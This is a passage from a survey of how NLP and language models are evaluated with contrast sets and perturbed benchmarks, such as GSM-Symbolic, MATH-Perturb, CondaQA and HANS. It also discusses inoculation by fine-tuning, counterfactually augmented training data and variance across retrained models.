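The BoolQ contrast set was in between. The best model had reached 79.3% by 2023, compared with 71.1% for RoBERTa in 2020, and the gap had shrunk from 15.0 points to 9.9. True progress may be smaller, since the best of many models tends to look better than one chosen in advance.

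Larger models generally did better, but size did not solve the problem. Every model scored above 89% on the ordinary test for detecting duplicate questions, but none scored above 95% on even half of CheckList's 53 tests for the same task. On seven of those tests, no model scored above 60%.

Better training data may help more than size. Gupta and colleagues also trained T5-11B on WANLI, an inference dataset that a language model and crowd workers wrote together. This version showed no marked drop on SNLI-hard, the crowd-revised SNLI pairs or any part of HANS. However, it scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test, so its other scores were being compared with a lower baseline.

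### Step-by-step reasoning and consistency

Training every model on every contrast set would have taken 570 runs, so for this part Gupta and colleagues used only Flan-T5-11B, which they prompted with an instruction and eight solved examples. The model's earlier training had included the training data for all of Gardner and colleagues' text datasets. Gupta and colleagues left out NLVR2, because it needs images, and parsing, because prompting did not work well enough.

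Consistency had risen a lot since 2020 on IMDb, ROPES, Quoref and MC-TACO, but was still low on all except IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, Flan-T5 did better than the 2020 models on the original examples, but without a matching gain in consistency.

Gupta and colleagues report that the model's consistency was much lower than its ordinary score on every set. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because even a model with no special weakness to edits would score lower on consistency than on accuracy.

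One attempt to improve the model's reasoning added explanations to the solved examples, so that the model would write out its steps before answering. This did not raise consistency on any dataset. Another attempt had the model answer several times and used the most common answer, which helped only on MC-TACO and MATRES. Two newer 13-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, were on average less consistent than Flan-T5.

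This result is about models that imitate written reasoning when prompted. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3-mini received extra training to reason at length before answering, and they do considerably better on the arithmetic tests below.

### New numbers, extra clauses and new methods

Controlled edits are easy to produce in mathematics because a program can recalculate the answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school questions, into templates. Each template has gaps for names and numbers, with conditions that keep the answer sensible, for example by requiring a whole number of apples. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models.

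Another version of the problems adds two further conditions, such as a discount on a phone bill above $10, so that they take more steps to solve. A different version adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one such problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

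| Model | 100 original problems (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Two added conditions (%) | Irrelevant clause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The results from changing the names and numbers in problems are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.1 points and o1-mini's rose by 1.5. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell by 5.9 points, but its original score comes from only 100 problems and has a standard error of 3.2 points.

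Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of the drops significant when they treated the original score as exact. They concede that the drops are not significant under the test other researchers have recommended, which allows for error in both scores. Although 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on the typical variant, a small difference in difficulty could have affected every model at once, because all of them were tested on the same 100 problems and the variants have slightly more three-digit answers.

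Adding an irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o's score by 31.8 points compared with its score on problems with new names and numbers, far more than chance could explain. Most models did no better even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. Some of these clauses might mislead people as well. One problem asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably wonder why the donation is there.

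*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests changes to a problem's numbers separately from changes to the method it requires. Twelve doctoral students wrote two edited versions of each of 279 problems, taken from the hardest in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. Both edits are small and change the answer, but the original method of solution still works after the "simple" edit and fails after the "hard" one.

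In one problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, will give a presentation. The chance that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. The hard edit puts the presenters in order and requires the first to sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter now has to be in the middle, so the chance is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still gave the original answer, 1/12.

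| Model | Original (%) | Same method works (%) | New method needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The strongest models did as well, or nearly as well, on the simple edits as on the original problems, which rules out memorised answers as the main source of their scores. By contrast, simple edits reduced the accuracy of MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from the MATH training set. On problems from the test set, which it had presumably not seen, its accuracy rose from 5.2% to 7.8%.

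All the models did worse when the method had to change. The paper's abstract gives a drop of 16.49 points for o1-mini relative to its score on the simple edits; relative to the originals, the drop is 15.8 points. But the editors deliberately made these problems harder as well as different, so even a student who understood both versions might make more mistakes on the second.

Huang and colleagues read 20 errors by each of two models, o1-mini and Claude, all on problems that the model had solved in an easier version. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude's (25%) to memorised methods. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that most of the mistakes were ordinary ones, such as a missed case or a slip in algebra.

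### Edits that keep the answer

The irrelevant clauses in GSM-Symbolic are label-preserving edits, while new numbers and new methods usually change the answer. The size of the drop doesn't track whether the answer changes. GPT-4o handled new numbers well but not irrelevant clauses. The drop seems to depend more on whether the steps that solve the original problem still solve the edited one, and whether the edit leads a model to add an unnecessary step.

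Rewording a question should be the mildest edit that leaves the correct answer unchanged. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested its effect on ARC, a school science test, using two open models of about 7 billion parameters. Each model answered questions that the other had reworded, with the answer options unchanged.

| Model that answers | Part of ARC | Original (%) | Reworded (%) |
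|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | easy | 90 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | challenge | 89 | 83 |
| Mistral-7B | easy | 84 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | challenge | 75 | 69 |

The losses are 6 to 10 points, but bad paraphrases could account for much of them. Automatic checks confirmed only that each new question was long enough and not identical to the old one, and Navarro Carranza found by hand that some paraphrases had added or dropped information. If a garbled question reduces a model to guessing among four options, garbling 9% of the questions would be enough to explain Qwen's whole loss on the easy part.

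Human paraphrases lowered scores much less in CondaQA, a 2022 dataset about negation. Its writers started from a passage with a negation and produced three edited versions. One expresses the negation differently, one changes what it applies to, and one removes it. In one passage, a fire destroyed nearly everything a man owned except a guitar and a car. An edit moves the guitar to the list of things destroyed, which changes the answer to whether he could still play it.

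Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, ran two recent models on it:

| What has to be right | People (%) | o3-mini (%) | Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original alone | 91.9 | 72.4 | 78.8 |
| Original and paraphrase | 93.6 | 69.6 | 76.5 |
| Original and changed scope | 86.5 | 55.5 | 62.8 |
| Original and removed negation | 88.2 | 56.9 | 67.3 |
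| All four versions | 81.6 | 45.9 | 48.5 |

The models' scores fell by less than 3 points when they also had to answer the paraphrase correctly, and by 11 to 17 points when they had to answer one of the other edited versions correctly instead. These differences are approximate because the rows don't cover exactly the same questions. If they did, people could not have done better on two versions than on one. The paraphrase row is also the easiest to pass without reading closely, because a model that gives the same answer to every version of a passage loses no points on paraphrases but fails whenever an edit changes the answer.

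### DROP on newer models

Ordinary benchmarks increasingly fail to distinguish the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found signs of this in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. Models might still have room to improve on contrast sets, but published reruns of the 2020 sets are scarce. Of the nine sets in this section's first table, only DROP has scores from a 2025 model that are easy to find, although scores for the others may exist.

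Gill and colleagues gave the two models three solved examples and used Gardner and colleagues' rule for counting an answer as correct.

| Model | F1 on the originals | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MTMSN, fine-tuned (2020) | 79.9 | 39.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 70.9 | 35.5 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 84.3 | 53.5 |

Here o3-mini beat the 2020 system, MTMSN, by 4.4 points of F1 but by 14.5 points of consistency. Llama scored slightly below MTMSN on both. MTMSN was trained on DROP and could learn how the dataset's writers phrase their answers, so Llama's lower scores don't prove that it reads less well.

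The newest models in any of the tests above date from early 2025, and several generations have followed. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether today's strongest models still fail on contrast sets.

Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new DROP questions and then add a reasoning step to each. All five models they tested were more consistent on these questions than on the human-written ones. GPT-4o's score rose from 34% on the human-written questions to 60% on the model-written ones, and o3-mini's rose from 60% to 76%, while Llama's rose by only 2 points. The scores are all even percentages, so there were probably about 50 pairs of each kind. The researchers also dropped model-written questions on which human readers disagreed, but they don't appear to have filtered the human-written ones in the same way, which may explain part of the gap. On CondaQA, the differences were less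 uniform, and the five models ranked differently on the model-written and human-written versions. o3-mini passed more of the model-written sets than Llama did, but fewer of the human-written ones.

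## Finding out why a score fell

A score can fall for several reasons, and more than one may apply at once. Researchers can't tell which from the score alone, so they need further checks.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on a shortcut | Compare its wrong answers with the ones the shortcut would give | Most of the errors match |
| The training data lacks the phenomenon | Train the model further on a few challenge examples | The gap closes and the ordinary score holds |
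| The new items are harder or mislabelled | Have people answer both versions | People's scores fall too |
| The edits have peculiarities of their own | Make similar edits that leave the answer unchanged | The score falls after these edits as well |
| Chance | Train the model again several times, and calculate the sampling error | The drop is within the usual variation |

A model's shortcuts usually occur alongside gaps in its training data, because training does little to correct a rule that the data rarely contradicts.

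### Comparing the model with people

If the edited items are simply harder, people should also do worse on them. Gardner and colleagues checked this by answering at least 100 pairs from each of four datasets, and none of them answered items they had edited.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | People's drop (points) | Model's drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
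| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |

On IMDb, harder items seem to explain almost none of the model's drop. On Quoref, they could explain nearly half of it.

The samples are too small to support finer conclusions. With 100 examples, the drop in people's score on PERSPECTRUM has a standard error of about 4 points, if their errors on the two versions are independent. The model's score fell only 3.4 points more than theirs, so the edits may have been no harder for the model than for people.

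In addition, the testers were researchers who knew what kinds of edits to expect, so outsiders' scores might fall more. On HANS, for example, crowd workers scored well below linguists. There is no human comparison for DROP and MC-TACO, where the models' scores fell furthest.

When people's scores fall, someone has to read the items they missed to find out whether these are difficult or mislabelled. Wrong labels become more common when researchers select items that models miss, but editing can introduce them too. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that language models sometimes return a text unchanged when asked to rewrite it for a different label. On one inference dataset, this happened most in languages with less training text, such as Hindi and Swahili. If such a copy stays in a test with its new label, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. A program can easily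 find exact copies.

### Traces of editing

Edited text can also differ from natural text in ways that hardly bother people but might confuse a model. Schmaltz (2019), in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, trained a BERT-based classifier to tell original film reviews from the crowd's revisions. It was right for 79.6% of 976 test reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. It did almost as well, at 77.8%, on a mix of originals and the experts' edits, although its training data contained no expert edits. The experts evidently left similar traces even though they knew the task.

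Some of the revisions contain odd phrases. One expert changed a recommendation to "go and see this film" into "go and avoid this film", and another changed "very very moving" into "very very missing". A crowd worker wrote "Highly, hugely not recommended!" Other traces of revision are subtler. In the reviews that Schmaltz examined, the word *not* occurred 217 times in the originals and 229 times in the revisions, but the revisions used it distinctively enough that it was one of the classifier's strongest cues.

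These traces don't prove that odd phrasing caused the drop. The two-way failure on IMDb doesn't settle the question either, because models could also fail in both directions if the originals and revisions differed in style.

A better check is to have the same editors rewrite some reviews without changing the verdict. If accuracy falls as much on these as on the reversed reviews, the style of the edits probably caused the drop. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) uses a control of this kind. It compares how automatic reviewers respond to versions of a paper with damaged reasoning and to versions with only neutral changes, such as a switch from American to British spelling.

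Schmaltz argues that natural data from another domain is generally a more informative test of sentiment models than edited reviews. Natural data avoids odd phrasing, but reviews from another site may contain many of the same cues that the edits were meant to break. Another option is to find pairs of natural examples that are almost alike, though film reviews rarely come in such pairs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of whether models' explanations help people predict their behaviour, does this with data tables by choosing real records that differ in only a few entries.

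### Inoculation

If a model fails because its training data has a gap, a few examples of the missing kind may be enough to fix it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned this idea into a test in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They trained a model on the ordinary data and measured its accuracy on the ordinary and challenge test sets. Then they continued training it on up to 1,000 challenge examples and measured both scores again.

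| Challenge score afterwards | Ordinary score afterwards | What Liu and colleagues infer | Tests with this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the ordinary score | About the same | The ordinary training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
| Still low | About the same | The model has a fundamental weakness | Spelling, length |
| Higher or unchanged | Lower | The two datasets conflict in some way | Numbers, distracting sentences in SQuAD |

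The inference model ESIM recovered over 90% of the accuracy it had lost on the word overlap and negation stress tests after training on only 100 challenge examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI's training set. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tests had exposed a gap in the training data rather than a limit of the model. But the result doesn't show that ESIM stopped relying on word overlap. Every hypothesis in the overlap test ends with "and true is true", so the model may only have learned to ignore those four words.

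**The gap remains.** Further training barely helped on misspelled words or on the length test. A version of ESIM that also processed the letters of each word did no better on misspellings, so the problem wasn't just that the whole words were unfamiliar. Still, "fundamental weakness" is a strong conclusion to draw from at most 1,000 examples, since a model might need more of them or a different training method. ESIM's accuracy on the length test was also less than 3 points below its ordinary accuracy before this training, so there was little gap to close.

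**The ordinary score falls.** ESIM closed the whole gap on the numbers test after 100 examples, but its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI dropped substantially. It is hard to believe that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples, and Liu and colleagues found an easier way to pass. Three rules, applied in order, label 82% of the test's 7,596 items correctly:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such items.
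2. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664.
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697.

These rules work only because of how Naik and colleagues generated the items, and they would cause errors on ordinary sentences. BiDAF, a reading comprehension model, probably learned a similar rule from the distracting sentences in SQuAD. After training on 400 examples, it recovered more than 60% of the score it had lost, but its ordinary score fell by a reported 7%. The distracting sentence always comes last, so a model can avoid it by ignoring the end of the passage, where the right answer sometimes is.

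We learn little from inoculation when nearly all the challenge items have the same label. Liu and colleagues left out the antonym test because every item in it is a contradiction, so a model would simply learn to give that answer.

The two scores also conflict in newer models. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), researchers trained RoBERTa to judge statements about tables, then inoculated it with 100 to 300 edited examples. Its accuracy rose on the edited tests and fell on the original ones. The researchers had expected a good model to handle both.

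### A synonym test for ELECTRA

Sanwal (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets*, applied the same method to SNLI. A program replaced verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the hypotheses with synonyms chosen at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and Sanwal then corrected the sentences by hand. ELECTRA-small, a compact language model from 2020, scored 89.9% on the ordinary validation data and 72.5% on the edited version. After fine-tuning on similar edits of training examples, it scored 85.5% on the edited version, with no change in its ordinary accuracy. (The paper's introduction gives 87.5%, but the abstract and results give 85.5%.)

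The synonyms are supposed to preserve the label, so this is not a contrast set in Gardner and colleagues' sense, despite the paper's title. ELECTRA's errors show only that changes that shouldn't matter affected its predictions.

Some of those errors may be correct answers. In one example, the premise describes a woman painting stars on a picture of the American flag, and the original hypothesis, "The woman is sewing", contradicts it. The edited hypothesis is "The woman is a tailor." ELECTRA answered "neutral", which seems right, because a tailor can paint. The test keeps the old label, "contradiction", so it counts this answer as wrong. Sanwal says that people could still label the edited sentences correctly, but reports no human score, so we can't tell how much of the 17.4-point drop comes from bad labels.

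The recovery of 13 points is also hard to interpret. ELECTRA may have learned more synonyms, which would be a real improvement. But the same program edited the training and test examples, so ELECTRA could also have learned to predict the faulty labels. A second test, with synonyms that people chose and checked, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Training on edited data as a remedy

If a few edited examples can close a gap, collecting thousands of them might produce a better model. Kaushik and colleagues got encouraging results with film reviews, even on text from other sources, but results for natural language inference have been worse.

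Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared three training sets for RoBERTa in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. The first held about 1,700 original SNLI pairs and crowdworkers' revisions of them, 8,300 pairs in all. The second held 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the third held only the 1,700 originals. They tested the models on MultiNLI to see whether any benefit carried over to other kinds of text. The models trained with revisions did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than those trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The models trained with revisions did worse than both on the negation stress test.

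This may be partly because five versions of one scene contain less variety than five different scenes. The set with revisions had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. Huang and colleagues note that writing a new pair seems to take about as long as editing an old one, so they see no obvious reason to pay crowd workers for edits as training data. They still recommend such edits for testing.

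Joshi and He (2021) offer another explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a premise describes a lady with two children who are eating a pizza. A worker changes "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by replacing *eating* with *drinking*. A model can learn from this pair that verbs matter. But the number is the same in both versions, so the pair doesn't teach the model that numbers matter, and it may miss the contradiction if someone changes *two* to *three*.

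They work this out for a simple linear model. Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1, genuine features with average yμᵣ, and spurious features with average yμₛ. An ideal edit reverses the label and moves all the genuine features to the other class's average, but leaves the spurious ones unchanged. In the combined original and edited data, the spurious features then have the same average for both labels, so the fitted model gives them no weight. If editors change only some of the genuine features, the model also gives no weight to the ones they leave unchanged.

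Partial edits can therefore be worse than none. Joshi and He prove this for a case where every feature has variance 1, μᵣ and μₛ each have length 1, and the spurious features are pure noise in the test data. In that case, partial edits increase the model's error if the edited features account for less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the squared length of μᵣ.

Their experiments with RoBERTa partly support this. They sorted the crowd's SNLI edits by type and trained on one type at a time, always with 1,400 examples. The table shows accuracy in percent on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

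| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Quantities changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

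Training on word replacements or insertions improved accuracy on the same type of edit but usually lowered it on the others. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements did less harm, probably because the category covers many kinds of change. Results were better on BoolQ, where training on word replacements improved accuracy on every other type of edit.

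The benefit also shrank with more data and stronger models. On MultiNLI, the SNLI edits helped only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With the full set of edits, BERT scored 60.2%, against 59.7% with the same amount of ordinary data. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text than BERT, scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% without them.

The edits even strengthened some existing artifacts. Most hypotheses with a negation were contradictions in the ordinary SNLI data, and the share was higher in the data with crowd edits. RoBERTa's accuracy on the negation stress test was 49.6% after training on the edits and 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs.

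It is also unclear how much a model learns from seeing an example next to its edited version. Schmaltz tested this by pairing original film reviews with revisions of *other* reviews. The table shows accuracy in percent, with 3,400 training reviews in each row.

| Training data | Originals | Crowd revisions | Expert edits | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92.8 | 88.7 | 82.4 | 77.8 |
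| Originals and their own revisions | 90.6 | 96.5 | 93.0 | 64.2 |
| Originals and revisions of other reviews | 89.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 75.1 |

Training on unmatched revisions produced 7.0 of the 7.8 points gained on the crowd's revisions and 8.8 of the 10.6 gained on the experts' edits. So most of the improvement came from exposure to the language of edited reviews, not from the matched pairs. Matching mattered more when the training set contained 19,000 originals, because unmatched revisions then produced only 2.3 of the 6.4 points gained on the crowd's revisions.

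The results on tweets show the risk of judging a remedy by edited tests alone. Training on matched pairs raised accuracy on both kinds of edited review but lowered it by 13.6 points on tweets, whereas BERT gained 3.6 points there in the study by Kaushik and colleagues. The choice of model explains some of the difference, because the loss was only 2.2 points when Schmaltz used a smaller BERT that ignores capital letters, like the one in Kaushik's study.

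More varied edits may work better for training. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that freer, machine-written rewrites of reviews helped sentiment models on new domains more than minimal edits did, as long as the rewrites stayed fairly similar to the originals. That fits Joshi and He's explanation. The best edits for training may therefore differ from the best edits for testing, where small changes make failures easier to interpret.

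### Training the same model again

Two copies of a model can learn different rules from the same data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. They tested every copy on MultiNLI and HANS. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the HANS rows cover only the items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

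| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 | below 0.5 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 | 12 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| HANS, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 | 4 |

The copies scored between 0% and 66.2% on sentences with swapped subject and object. In the original HANS study, BERT got all of these sentences wrong and scored 16% on the whole lexical overlap part, one standard deviation below the copies' average. Testing a different copy could have made the failure look much milder. The general conclusion still holds, because no copy did much better than chance on lexical overlap and all of them did badly on the other two parts.

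More test items wouldn't remove this uncertainty. The lexical overlap row already covers 5,000 sentences, so its sampling error is well under one point. But if we train two identical models once each, their scores will typically differ by about 17 points (12 × √2). So a new method that beats BERT by 15 points on this part of HANS, with one run of each, may be no better. With nine runs of each model, the standard error of each average would fall to 4 points.

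*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found the same 100 models fall into two groups. One group uses grammar to some extent, while the other treats a sentence almost as a bag of words. The groups occupy separate regions of the space of possible weights, so a small adjustment would not move a model from one group to the other.

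Ordinary tests can hide such differences or exaggerate them. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), researchers fine-tuned BERT-base 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of its test scores was 0.80 points, but they estimate that it would fall to 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For BERT-large, they estimate a fall only from 2.24 to 2.08 points, so nearly all the variation reflected real differences between the trained models.

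Retraining also helps find bad labels. All 100 copies of BERT missed the same 526 of MultiNLI's 9,815 validation examples, and McCoy and colleagues think that some of these are mislabeled. In one, the hypothesis attributes a figure on empty hospital beds to a report that the premise never mentions, but the gold label is entailment.

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial language model to see whether its score would change. Repeating the test with different prompts and several attempts per question only measures how stable the existing model's answers are.

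### What failure and success can prove

If a model fails a negation test, fails again on further runs, and people have confirmed the labels, that is good evidence that the model lacks the skill or can't apply it reliably. It doesn't show that the model can't learn the skill. BERT, for example, did poorly on HANS at first but did well after training on similar examples.

Success is weaker evidence than failure, because a different shortcut could also produce the right answers. Suppose a sentiment model reverses its prediction whenever a sentence contains the word *not*. It would correctly label "The film is not good" as negative and pass a test made of such sentences. But it would also label "The film is not only good but moving" as negative. Adding sentences of the second kind would expose this rule, though perhaps not a more complicated one. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets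 have only "negative predictive power", since nobody can write every possible edit of an example. They note that ordinary tests and challenge sets have the same limit. Success on many varied edits still provides some evidence, because fewer shortcuts could explain it.

We can't tell from either result how often a model will make mistakes in use, because that depends on how common each kind of input is. If a share fₖ of inputs is of kind k, and the model gets a share eₖ of those wrong, its overall error rate is the sum of fₖ × eₖ over all kinds.

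For example, suppose a sentiment model misreads 80% of sentences with a late negation ("I thought it would be awful, but it wasn't") and 5% of all other sentences. If 1% of a company's messages contain a late negation, the model will misread 5.75% of the messages. If 20% do, it will misread 20%. The challenge score is the same in both cases, but fixing the problem completely would lower the error rate from 5.75% to 4.95% in the first case and from 20% to 4% in the second.

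To estimate the error rate, the company would have to label a random sample of its own messages.
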